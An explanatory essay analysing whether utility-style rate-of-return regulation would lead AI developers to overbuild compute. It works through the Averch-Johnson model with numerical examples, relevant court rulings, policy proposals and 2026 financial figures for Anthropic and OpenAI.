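# Would a regulated return on capital make AGI developers overbuild compute?

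## Utility regulation and the idea of applying it to AI developers

Under public utility regulation, a government lets a private company be the sole or main supplier of an essential service, such as electricity or water, and in return controls its prices and limits its profit. Private utilities regulated this way deliver about 70% of the electricity and 95% of the natural gas in the United States, according to *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026), a model bill from the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group.

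In the past few years, several legal scholars, columnists and politicians have suggested treating AI companies, including the developers of the most advanced models, as utilities too. Some of these developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. No government regulates an AI developer as a utility today.

A traditional utility earns its profit on the capital it has invested, so it may gain by investing more than it needs to. AI developers already spend heavily on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power supply that train and run their models. The chips lose value within a few years, whereas a power line lasts for decades. Whether a regulated return would lead these firms to build too much depends on how regulators calculate that return and on what counts as too much.

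### How a utility earns its profit

Utility regulation has roots in English common law, which required innkeepers, carriers and others in a "common calling" to serve all comers at reasonable prices. In a 2007 survey of monopoly regulation, the economist Paul Joskow traces the idea from there to the American railroad commissions of the late nineteenth century, and then to the independent commissions whose engineers, accountants and economists now oversee utility prices. He describes the goal as allowing a regulated firm just enough profit to induce it to supply the service efficiently.

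Commissions usually aim at that target by adding up costs. An article in the journal American Affairs describes the arithmetic as one big division problem: the utility's total costs go on top, the volume of service it sells goes underneath, and the answer is the price per unit. The figure on top is the revenue requirement, the yearly revenue that the regulator lets the firm collect:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

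Operating costs are the year's running expenses, such as wages, electricity and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of a long-lived asset over its life, so that customers repay a share of it each year. The rate base is the undepreciated value of the firm's investments, which customers have not yet repaid. The allowed return is the yearly percentage that the regulator lets the firm earn on the rate base, and it covers the interest on the firm's debt and the profit of its shareholders.

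Suppose an AI developer has a rate base of $100 billion, of which $60 billion is new accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that do the calculations AI models need) and $40 billion is new buildings. The regulator writes off the accelerators evenly over 5 years and the buildings evenly over 40, so depreciation is $13 billion a year, $12 billion of it on the accelerators. With operating costs of $30 billion, taxes of $3 billion and an allowed return of 10%, the firm may collect $56 billion from its customers that year. Given the risk, investors require a return of 8% a year, which is the firm's cost of capital. The table compares this case with two variations, each with another $5 billion of spending.

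| $ billion, one year | Starting case | $5 billion more on operations | $5 billion more on accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Depreciation | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Taxes (held fixed) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Return, 10% of rate base | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Revenue requirement | 56 | 61 | 57.5 |
| Return above the 8% cost of capital | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |

A regulated developer earns a return on invested capital but only recovers its operating costs. If it spends an extra $5 billion on electricity and engineers, customers pay $5 billion more and investors still get $10 billion. If it spends the money on accelerators instead, customers pay only $1.5 billion more that year, but investors get an additional $500 million. Of this, $400 million covers the cost of the new capital and $100 million is a gain.

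Utilities can pass on to customers only the operating costs they incurred prudently, according to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*. Commissions also set prices ahead of time from estimated costs, so a firm that spends less than estimated can keep the saving until the next review. The rate base shrinks as customers repay it. By the end of the first year they have repaid $13 billion, and unless the developer invests again, its return the next year will be 10% of $87 billion.

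### What counts as a fair return

American regulators cannot set the allowed return as low as they like, because the Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and a low enough price amounts to a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the standard in *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923). A West Virginia commission had valued a water company's property at $460,000 and allowed a 6% return on it, which the Court held was too low. Under the standard, a utility is entitled to the return that other businesses with similar risks are earning at the same time in the same region, but it has no constitutional right to the profits of "speculative ventures".

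Two decades later, the U.S. Supreme Court gave regulators more discretion in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944). Hope, a subsidiary of Standard Oil, wanted a return of at least 8% on a rate base of $66 million, which it derived from the cost of reproducing its property. The commission instead took what the company had actually spent, subtracted depreciation, made some smaller additions and arrived at $33.7 million. It allowed a return of 6.5% on that base, or $2.19 million a year, and counted gas purchases, taxes and depreciation separately as costs. Hope was then earning at least $5.8 million, so the commission ordered it to cut its yearly revenue by the difference, $3.6 million. The Court upheld the order. It held that the result matters, not the method of calculation, and that a return is adequate if it matches returns on investments of similar risk and lets the company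 keep its credit and attract capital.

Both rulings tie the allowed return to the cost of capital, so the two-point gap in the worked example reflects an assumption that regulators err on the generous side, not a legal requirement. A regulator could easily err with an AI developer. In Hope's case, the commission could call the company a "seasoned enterprise" because it had decades of accounts and established markets, and the bonds of similar firms yielded close to 3%. A company trying to build AGI has no such record, and a regulator would have to decide which other businesses carry "corresponding risks" before it could set a percentage.

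### Who wants AI to be a utility, and what they mean

People who call AI a utility often mean something other than this formula. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used the word in March 2026 at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports him saying that intelligence would be like electricity or water, "and people buy it from us on a meter". Altman was describing a way of charging. AI companies already charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and metering tokens does not cap their price. The article interprets the remark as a tacit admission that AI will need public subsidy, and notes that Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had earlier suggested federal backing for the company's investments, then retreated from the idea. That interpretation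 is Gizmodo's inference, and even if it is right, a subsidy or a guarantee is different from a limit on profit.

Others use "utility" to mean public ownership. In a June 2026 column reprinted as The Sun Daily's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026), Reuters columnist Mike Dolan asks whether AI firms might one day count as state-run utilities. He starts from Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies and hold them in a sovereign wealth fund, and from President Donald Trump's apparent interest in something similar. He notes that Washington had already taken a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a legislative proposal for an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund with a mandate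 that includes worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency. Each year it would pay out 5% of its value for direct payments to Americans and for services such as health care. Such a fund benefits when the companies' value rises, while a rate regulator's task is to hold their profits down, so the two could easily conflict.

*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, emphasizes safety. It compares foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products, to electric infrastructure. It opens with an OpenAI report that the company's models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and a report commissioned by the state of California on models that deceive. It also proposes a public jobs program for workers whom AI displaces. For the safety argument, controlling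 capital spending matters mainly if more compute makes the dangers worse, which is a different concern from high prices.

The most developed legal case for regulating AI developers as utilities is *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), by Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Sitaraman describes utility law as covering railroads, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths, as well as electricity and water. No single feature defines a utility, but utilities tend to supply services that many other activities need, and something usually weakens competition among them, such as economies of scale or the cost of switching to another supplier. Sitaraman insists that utility law has never followed a single design. Its goals include preventing high prices, providing universal access and reliable service, and building infrastructure at scale. A regulator with that last goal may want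 a utility to invest more than it otherwise would.

Courts would probably not block price control. Joskow writes that until the 1930s the Supreme Court allowed it only where, roughly, the product was a necessity and its production was a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply the whole market at the lowest cost. Since then American governments have controlled the prices of milk, taxi rides and apartments, none of which is a natural monopoly.

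Earlier work describes more fully what Sitaraman and others would do with this legal power. It divides the AI industry into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for the GPUs used in AI, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. One of their remedies is structural separation, which bars a company from operating in two layers at once. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake. Under a similar rule, a cloud provider could not also sell AI models in competition with its own customers.

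Nondiscrimination rules are milder because they let the company stay in both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as it treats itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* also draws on the example of the railroads, which had secretly given Standard Oil rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid in full. When PBS asked Sitaraman whether such rules would force companies to give their technology away, he said that users would still pay, but that companies could not charge one business more than another. The rules do not limit how high the common price can be, so a cloud company could comply while renting accelerators to everyone at three times their cost. Much of Asad Ramzanali's plan for the cloud industry, as summarized on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, would also leave price levels unrestricted.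 The plan combines separation, neutrality and interoperability (making it easy to move between providers) with designation as critical infrastructure.

Some of these writers would add a public competitor. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) use "public AI" to mean publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, along with utility-style regulation of private firms. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives owned by their users, and quote the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's view that a cooperative avoids the costs of both monopoly and rate regulation.

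Nobody appears to have specified a rate base for an AI developer. Narechania and Sitaraman come nearest. They observe that regulators have sometimes set prices directly while ensuring a reasonable return on invested capital, as in the formula above. For AI, however, they ask cloud providers for open access and "transparent, uniform, publicly available prices". They do not say which assets would earn a return, over how many years customers would pay for them, or what the percentage would be. No AI developer is yet under full cost-of-service regulation, so any prediction about how one would spend has to rely on the experience of other industries. OpenAI's former profit cap offers little guidance, since it limited investors to a lifetime multiple of each investment, not a yearly percentage of the undepreciated value of the firm's assets.

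### Three meanings of "overbuilding"

Critics of utilities often say that they overbuild, which can mean that they use more capital than the cheapest way of producing their output would require. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, makes this complaint about American electric utilities. It argues that their "guaranteed" return on every dollar of physical investment gives them a reason to overbuild, overpay and resist reforms that would reduce their capital spending. "Guaranteed" is too strong, since the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Hope case that regulation does not ensure a business any net revenue. The last column of the table shows the incentive, and economists call its result the Averch–Johnson effect. An AI developer would overbuild in this sense if it spent $5 billion on accelerators when $3 billion of software engineering would have let its existing chips do the same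 work, even if all the new chips were in constant use. The regulated developer would not necessarily own more compute than it would have bought in an unregulated race with its rivals, because overbuilding is measured against the cheapest way of producing the same output.

Overbuilding can also mean having more capacity than customers use. Electricity regulators face this problem now, partly because of AI. If a utility builds power plants for a new data center, including the reserve it must hold for reliability, and ends up with more than the data center needs, someone has to pay for the excess. Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* describes an Idaho bill, HB 911, that makes large new data centers responsible for investments the utility would not have needed without them. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be idle accelerators. A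 used-and-useful test, which keeps assets that customers do not need out of the rate base, could make investors pay for them. Excess capacity can also arise without regulation. Sitaraman and Narechania recall that competing American railroads laid track at great expense, fought over prices until they went bankrupt or merged, and left abandoned lines behind. They suggest that restricting entry might prevent similar waste among AI model developers. If so, utility regulation would reduce this kind of overbuilding.

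A developer might also build more compute than is safe for society, which is closest to the fear behind the Jacobin essay. A firm could choose the cheapest mix of chips and engineers, keep every accelerator running for paying customers, and still train models that help someone make a biological weapon. The revenue requirement does not include harm to people who are neither customers nor investors, so a commission could set every price correctly and still approve the spending.

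## Why a capped return can make a firm choose too much capital

The standard theory of how a limit on returns distorts investment dates from 1962. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modeled a monopoly that seeks the largest possible profit while a regulator limits its return on capital, and applied the model to the American telephone and telegraph industry. They concluded that the firm does not produce its output at the lowest cost. It substitutes capital for labor beyond the point where the swap saves money. (They also argued that it may expand into other regulated markets at a loss.)

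According to the thesis quoted in Corey (1971), *The Averch and Johnson Proposition*, a firm chooses too much capital when the allowed return is above its cost of capital but below the return it would earn without regulation. A cap above that unregulated return would change nothing.

### The model

The firm has two inputs, K and L. For an AI developer, K can stand for the dollar value of its compute and L for the labor of its researchers, who each cost w a year. The firm can partly substitute one for the other, since it needs fewer chips if its researchers find a more efficient way to train a model, and less of that research if it has plenty of chips. R(K, L) is the yearly revenue from what K and L produce together, allowing for the lower price the firm must charge to sell more.

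Holding a dollar of compute for a year costs r + δ, where r is the cost of capital and δ (delta) is the fraction of its value that the compute loses to depreciation. The textbook version of the model, which Joskow sets out, has no depreciation. Adding it takes little work, and it matters a great deal for assets that wear out quickly. The firm's profit is

Profit = R(K, L) − wL − (r + δ)K

This is profit in the economist's sense, meaning what is left after investors have received the return they require. The regulator looks at a different figure, the income left after wages and depreciation, and holds it to the allowed return s on the rate base:

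R(K, L) − wL − δK ≤ sK

If the cap binds, the two sides are equal, and substituting one expression into the other gives a very short formula for profit:

Profit = (s − r)K

Once the cap binds, the firm's profit depends only on the size of its rate base. With s at 10% and r at 8%, each dollar of compute adds two cents a year to profit, regardless of how much it contributes to output. The firm will therefore want the largest stock of compute on which it can still earn 10%. That stock is limited because each addition to output sells for less, so the average return on compute would eventually fall below the cap.

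To see how far the firm goes, economists attach a multiplier, λ (lambda), to the constraint and maximize

R − wL − (r + δ)K − λ[R − wL − (s + δ)K]

The multiplier λ is how much the firm's profit would rise if the regulator let it keep one more dollar a year above the cap. It is zero if the cap does not bind and between zero and one if it does.

R_K is the extra revenue from one more dollar of compute (its marginal revenue product), and R_L is the extra revenue from one more researcher. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives (1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0. Because λ is less than one, R_L = w. The firm hires researchers until the last one brings in as much revenue as they cost, as an unregulated firm would.

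For compute, the derivative gives

(1 − λ)R_K = r + δ − λ(s + δ)

The right-hand side equals (1 − λ)(r + δ) − λ(s − r), so dividing through by 1 − λ leaves

R_K = r + δ − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

An unregulated firm would stop buying compute when R_K had fallen to the true cost, r + δ. The regulated firm carries on past that point, as if compute were cheaper than it is, and the last term is the size of the imaginary discount. (Joskow prints the fraction as λ/(1 + λ), but the first-order conditions in the same passage give λ/(1 − λ).)

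A firm produces a given output at the lowest cost when the last dollar spent on compute adds as much output as the last dollar spent on researchers. This requires the ratio of their marginal products, R_K/R_L, to equal the ratio of their prices, (r + δ)/w. The regulated firm pays the true wage but acts as if capital cost less than it does, so its R_K/R_L is too low and it uses too much compute per researcher.

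### An example with long-lived assets

Suppose revenue follows the formula R = A·K^0.4·L^0.4, where the constant A reflects the size of the market. Doubling both inputs then raises revenue by about 74%. Suppose also that compute lasts 40 years, like a building or a power line, so δ is 2.5%. (This is a simplification, since straight-line depreciation takes a fixed share of the original cost, while the model takes a fixed share of the current rate base.) The true cost of a dollar of compute is then 8% + 2.5%, or 10.5 cents a year.

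With this formula, the marginal revenue product of either input is 0.4 times revenue divided by the amount of the input. The rule for hiring, R_L = w, therefore means that researchers' pay takes 40% of revenue. The remaining 60% has to cover depreciation and the allowed return, which come to 12.5% of the rate base:

0.6R = 0.125K, so R/K = 0.208 and R_K = 0.4 × 0.208 = 8.3%

The firm keeps adding compute until the last dollar invested brings in 8.33 cents a year, although that dollar costs the firm 10.5 cents a year. It therefore chooses between capital and labor as if capital cost 8.33 cents. Since the ratio of capital to labor is inversely proportional to the price of capital the firm acts on, the ratio ends up at 10.5/8.33 = 1.26 times the cheapest one, or 26% too high.

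The table gives the example in dollars, with A set so that an unregulated monopolist would own $100 billion of compute. The last column shows the cheapest way to produce the regulated firm's output.

| $ billion (yearly, except compute) | Unregulated monopolist | Regulated, 10% allowed return | Cheapest way to match the regulated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 200 | 178 |
| Researchers' pay | 10.5 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
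| Cost of compute, at 10.5% | 10.5 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| Total cost | 21.0 | 37.7 | 37.4 |
| Revenue | 26.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Profit | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Return after wages and depreciation | 13.25% | 10% | 10.4% |

The bottom row shows why the regulated firm avoids the cheapest mix. Replacing $22 billion of compute with another $2 billion a year of research would save the firm money and raise its return to 10.4%. But the regulator would bring the return back down to 10%, and the firm would then earn its two-point margin on $178 billion instead of $200 billion.

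In this example λ is 0.52, which means that letting the firm keep an extra dollar a year would raise its profit by only 52 cents. To take the dollar, the firm would have to move toward a smaller, higher-priced business. It would shed about $24 of compute and lose the two-cent margin on each of those dollars, or 48 cents in total. The firm is also willing to buy compute that does not pay for itself, because that compute raises the amount it is allowed to earn. The last dollar of compute costs 10.5 cents a year and brings in 8.3, a loss of about 2.2 cents. But it entitles the firm to collect 12.5 cents from customers, which is 4.2 cents more than it brings in. The firm can use that spare allowance to keep earnings from the rest of its business that would otherwise have exceeded the cap. At 52 cents on the dollar, the spare allowance is worth 2.2 cents, which just covers the loss.

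Although the ratio is 26% too high, the added cost is small. The regulated firm spends $37.7 billion a year where $37.4 billion would do, an excess of about $250 million, or 0.7%. Near the cheapest mix, a little more compute saves almost as much in pay as it costs, so the waste becomes large only when the firm moves far from that mix. These numbers give little support to the worry that utility-style regulation of AI would be expensive for customers. There is more reason for concern about the amount of compute, because the regulated firm owns twice as much as the unregulated monopolist.

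Most of that doubling, however, comes from higher output, and only a small part from the distorted mix of inputs. The cap stops the firm from charging the monopoly price, so it sells more, and producing that larger output at the lowest cost would still take $178 billion of compute. The distortion accounts for the other $22 billion. If output doubles whenever both inputs double, the regulated firm produces 78% more than the monopolist and charges 11% less, which is roughly what supporters of price regulation want.

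### What the model does not prove

Baumol and Klevorick (1970), in *Input Choices and Rate-of Return Regulation*, examined the propositions associated with Averch and Johnson's 1962 paper. They upheld the central one, that a profit-maximizing firm under a binding cap uses a higher ratio of capital to labor than would minimize the cost of the output it produces. They rejected the claim, which many economists mistakenly thought Averch and Johnson had proved, that the firm must also use a higher ratio and produce more than it would without regulation.

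The difference is whether one compares the regulated firm with the unregulated monopolist or with the cheapest way of producing the same output. In the example above, the cheapest ratio is the same at every scale, so the regulated firm's ratio is 26% above both the monopolist's and the cheapest. With other technologies, the cheapest ratio can vary with scale. Suppose that an AI developer can serve a few large customers almost entirely with machines, but that serving a mass market takes many people to adapt the models, check their output and deal with complaints. A cap that pushes the developer into the mass market could leave it with less compute per employee than it had as an unregulated monopolist, though it would still have more than the cheapest way of serving that market requires.

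Output need not rise either. The regulated firm employs more capital but may employ less labor, so the net effect on output depends on the technology, according to *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, lecture notes from City University in London. By the formula for R_K, the regulated firm behaves like an unregulated firm that can buy capital at a discount (8.3 cents instead of 10.5 in the example), and firms normally produce more when an input gets cheaper. The exception is an input that suits small-scale production, so that the cheapest way to expand uses less of it. A discount on such an input favors the small-scale method and makes expansion less attractive. Compute does not look like this kind of input, since developers generally need more of it to serve more users or train larger models. For an AI developer with real monopoly power, the model therefore points to more output as well as more compute,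 but this conclusion depends on a judgment about AI technology and does not follow from the cap alone.

Baumol and Klevorick also looked at a firm that maximizes sales revenue instead of profit, which may describe some fast-growing technology companies better. They found that regulation pushes this firm toward more labor relative to capital. This happens, for instance, if the firm must pay its shareholders the full allowed return and cares only about growth beyond that. Each dollar of compute then costs it s + δ, or 12.5 cents in the example, when the true cost is 10.5 cents, so it chooses a ratio of capital to labor 16% below the cheapest one. The bias toward capital therefore depends on the firm valuing the two-point margin as profit.

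### Why a lower allowed return leads to more capital

In the model, narrowing the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital makes the distortion worse, even though the distortion seems to come from that gap. The closer the allowed return is to the cost of capital, the more capital the firm wants. Baumol and Klevorick list this among their propositions and call it paradoxical.

The firm aims to hold the largest stock of compute on which it can earn the allowed return. The average return falls as the stock grows, so a firm allowed to earn 12% can increase the value of its stock only until its average return drops to 12%, while a firm allowed only 9% can continue until its return drops to 9%. The firm earns a thinner margin on each dollar under the lower cap, but the best it can do is earn that margin on as many dollars as possible. The table shows how the example changes as the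 regulator lowers the allowed return.

| Allowed return | Compute, $ billion | Capital–labor ratio above the cheapest | Yearly profit, $ billion | Cost above the cheapest mix | Price below the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25% or more | 100 | 0% | 5.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 128 | 9% | 5.1 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 26% | 4.0 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 9% | 257 | 37% | 2.6 | 1.2% | 15% |
| Just above 8% | 337 | 50% | Close to 0 | 2.1% | 18% |

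A profit-maximizing monopolist with no cap on its return produces at the lowest cost because it keeps every dollar it saves. The City University notes conclude from this that the distortion comes mainly from the existence of the constraint, not from s being above r. As the regulator tightens the cap, the firm keeps less of what it saves by choosing inputs well. In the algebra, s − r shrinks, but the fraction λ/(1 − λ) that multiplies it grows proportionally more. When the allowed return drops from 10% to 9%, for example, s − r halves while the fraction rises from about 1.1 to 2.8. The imaginary discount on capital therefore grows, from 2.2 cents on the dollar at an allowed return of 10% to almost 3.5 cents just above 8%.

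If the allowed return is exactly 8%, the firm has no incentive to add capital, because s equals r and its profit, (s − r)K, is zero whatever it does. The firm could own $305 billion of compute, use the cheapest mix and sell at cost, which would be best for its customers. It could also own $337 billion and use 50% too much compute per researcher, or run a small, wasteful business that just covers its costs. In the model, it has no reason to prefer any of these. The City University notes compare the situation to a contract that reimburses every expense, which gives the firm no motive to keep costs down. If the allowed return falls below 8%, investors lose on every dollar they put in, and the firm will invest as little as the law allows.

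A conscientious regulator that follows the Bluefield and Hope rulings will aim for the bottom of the table and will probably miss slightly. If it aimed for 8% and allowed 8.2%, the developer would have a weak financial reason, worth a fifth of a cent a year per dollar of capital, to build more than three times as much compute as an unregulated monopolist would. Managers probably would not act on so small a gain, and economists who tested the model on real utilities have had limited success finding the effect.

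Customers still do better in the lower rows of this example, because prices fall with each row and the waste never exceeds 2.1% of costs. Joskow reports a result from two 1971 papers, one by Klevorick and one by Eytan Sheshinski, that some intermediate allowed return best balances lower prices against a worse mix of inputs. In the example that return is about 8.6%, if one adds together the gains of customers and investors and ignores everyone else. Joskow points out that a regulator would need to know the firm's technology, input prices and demand to work this out, and that a regulator that knew all this could simply calculate the right mix and penalize the firm for departing from it. If compute harms outsiders, the calculation changes, and a regulator worried about dangerous models might prefer the higher prices and smaller data centers that come with a 12% return.

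### Whether the firm would buy useless capital

An Averch–Johnson firm uses all its compute productively and gets as much output as it can from its inputs. Gold-plating, which critics often accuse utilities of, is different because it pads the rate base with equipment nobody needs. Joskow stresses the contrast with ordinary managerial slack, in which a firm could produce more with the same inputs but doesn't bother. He writes that this slack is what concerns policymakers and what empirical studies of regulation have found.

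The example shows why the firm prefers useful compute to idle compute. A dollar spent on accelerators that sit in a warehouse costs 10.5 cents a year and raises the amount the firm may collect by 12.5 cents. With λ at 0.52, that allowance is worth 6.5 cents, so the firm loses 4 cents. At the same point, a dollar of working compute breaks even. The same preference appears when a 10% cap is imposed on an unregulated monopolist with $100 billion of compute and a return of 13.25%. If the firm keeps its size and gives up the excess earnings, it makes a profit of $2 billion a year. If it buys $26 billion of idle chips, its return falls to 10% and its profit rises to $2.5 billion. If it instead expands to $200 billion with working compute, it makes $4 billion.

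Zajac (1972), in *Note on "Gold Plating" or "Rate Base Padding"*, found that padding is profitable only under certain conditions. The firm must have run out of investments that add to its income while still earning more than the cap allows, so that only money-losing investments can lower its return. Its use of capital and labor must also change in particular ways as it grows, which economists call its expansion path.

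This could happen if every accelerator needs a fixed amount of staff time and the developer already serves everyone whose payments would cover the wages. Adding accelerators without staff would then produce nothing, and adding both would bring in less than the extra wages. If the developer's return is still 13.25%, it can no longer expand to $200 billion, and the $26 billion of idle chips becomes its best choice. In practice, the bottleneck could be electricity or training data instead of staff. A developer that is already at its cap and has more chips than it can power would lose little by buying more.

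The City University notes suggest instead that a firm has reason to gold-plate when its marginal revenue is negative, meaning that selling more would reduce its total revenue. In the model here, a firm that can adjust its workforce never reaches that point. It hires researchers only while the last one adds at least as much revenue as the wage, so additional output must still raise total revenue.

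A firm can also pad its rate base by overpaying for equipment. *Regulation and Conspiracy* (1965), an article in the *American Economic Review*, starts from the fact that an unregulated firm must lose profit when the price of any input rises. For a regulated utility, input prices help determine how much profit it may earn, so a higher price for equipment is less clearly a loss. In the example with flexible inputs, overpaying still reduces profit. If accelerators cost 10% more, the rate base the developer can support shrinks by about 17%, and its profit falls by the same proportion. The firm with the rigid technology, however, could spend the $26 billion on higher prices for chips that it does use. This would enlarge the rate base as much as buying idle chips would, and an inspector would find every machine running.

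The firm can also justify capacity more subtly, through its prices. Demand for AI services varies over the day, and a developer that charges more at busy hours, or offers discounts at night, can serve the same customers with fewer accelerators. An unregulated firm adopts this practice, called peak-load pricing, when the savings on equipment outweigh the trouble. Joskow notes that under some conditions a firm with a capped return earns more by leaving peaks in demand alone, because leveling them out would reduce its capital relative to its labor, though the effect can also go the other way. Customers do need the accelerators bought for a few busy hours, but better pricing could have made many of them unnecessary.

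## Whether those conditions would hold at an AI developer

The Averch–Johnson model applies only if the cap limits the firm's earnings and the allowed return is above the firm's cost of capital. The firm must also be able to substitute capital for other inputs, and the regulator must lower prices as soon as earnings pass the cap. Each of these assumptions has at times been false for utilities, and some would fit an AI developer even less well.

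### Whether the cap would bind

A limit on returns does not affect a firm that earns less than the limit. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blames the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs it much more than compute under multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its spending on short-term compute at $5 billion.

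OpenAI is much further from any cap. In the same quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in company stock, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026), so the full loss was at least $13.5 billion.

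Whether Anthropic would hit a 10% cap depends on what a regulator counted as a cost. Its expenses included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, and American commissions often refuse to charge customers for a utility's donations. Anthropic's own adjusted measure also leaves out stock pay, and on that basis it had a profit margin of 15%. A regulator would have less reason to accept this, since employees who got no stock would want more cash. The table multiplies each quarterly figure by four and shows how small the rate base would have to be for the cap to bind. (It ignores taxes.)

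| Operating income, third quarter of 2026 | Quarter, $ billion | Yearly rate, $ billion | 10% cap binds if the rate base is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported | −0.6 | −2.3 | Never binds |
| Anthropic, without the donation charge | 1.4 | 5.7 | $57 billion |
| Anthropic, without the donation charge or stock pay | 2.5 | 10.2 | $102 billion |
| OpenAI, without stock pay | −10.9 | −43.6 | Never binds |

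A developer that rents most of its compute might have a small rate base, and then even a modest profit would exceed the cap. But Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and part of this is for dedicated capacity of its own. If a quarter of the $895 billion entered the rate base, Anthropic could earn $22 billion a year before reaching the cap.

These are the results of companies in a price war. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and Dina notes that OpenAI's growth came partly from aggressive price cuts. A monopoly charter, which gives one company the exclusive right to supply a service, would end the price war. Suppose each developer had a rate base of $100 billion, on which it could earn $2.5 billion a quarter. Starting from its reported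 loss, Anthropic would need about $3.1 billion more revenue, or prices 18% higher if customers bought as much as before. OpenAI would need another $16 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it would have to charge more than two and a half times as much, and many customers would leave before prices rose that far.

A charter would also let a developer spend less, because it would no longer have to match rivals' new models. Anthropic would therefore probably reach the cap as a monopolist. OpenAI would need large savings as well as higher prices to reach it. If the government capped returns but left the developers competing, the cap would often not affect how much compute they bought.

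Even a monopoly can earn less than its allowed return. American electric utilities had exclusive territories in the 1970s, but Eastman (1986) studied 1973 to 1982 and found that they did not earn their allowed return after 1974. Fuel prices and interest rates were rising in those years, and the utilities' own price increases came late.

### Whether the allowed return would exceed the cost of capital

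The worked examples put the cost of capital at 8%, but a regulator would have to estimate it. American utilities raise about half their money as debt and half as equity, according to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. The cost of the debt is easy to find because lenders state an interest rate. Shareholders state no such rate, so commissions rely on financial models and a good deal of judgment. A common choice is the capital asset pricing model:

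Cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is the yield on government bonds, and the market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general. A company's β (beta) measures how strongly its share price moves with the market, so a share with a β of 2 tends to rise or fall 2% when the market rises or falls 1%. If government bonds pay 4% and the premium is 5 percentage points, a utility with a β of 0.6 has a cost of equity of 7%, while an AI developer with a β of 2 has one of 14%.

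Analysts usually estimate β from several years of share prices, but Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026. A few weeks of prices cannot give a reliable β, especially when they move as much as Anthropic's did on the first day. The shares sold for $83 in the IPO (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), opened 34% higher (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), about 13% below the first trade.

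Commissions also often use discounted cash flow, which in its simplest form adds the dividend yield to the expected growth of the dividend. If a utility pays 4% of its share price in dividends and investors expect those dividends to grow 4% a year, its cost of equity is 8%. For a company that pays no dividend, the estimate depends almost entirely on a forecast of distant profits. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, valued Anthropic using the company's own figures and encouraged readers to assume other paths for the business. His revenue estimates for 2036 run from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收* (2026). Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, accepts that one can perhaps forecast the cash flows of a mature electricity utility, but doubts that anyone can do so for a company whose main product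 is only a few years old.

Better data would not fully solve the problem, because regulation would change the risk that the regulator is trying to measure. Anthropic's share price reflects hopes of very large profits, which a cap would rule out. A monopoly charter and prices that cover costs would reduce the risk of losses. The company's β before regulation could therefore be a poor guide to its β afterward.

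A cap also lowers the average return on a risky investment. Suppose a new data center has an even chance of earning 20% or nothing, so that its average return is 10%. A 10% cap would reduce that average to 5%, because the data center would then earn either 10% or nothing. The effect is small for a power line, whose return varies within a narrow range. An AI developer's investors would want either a much higher cap or some protection from losses.

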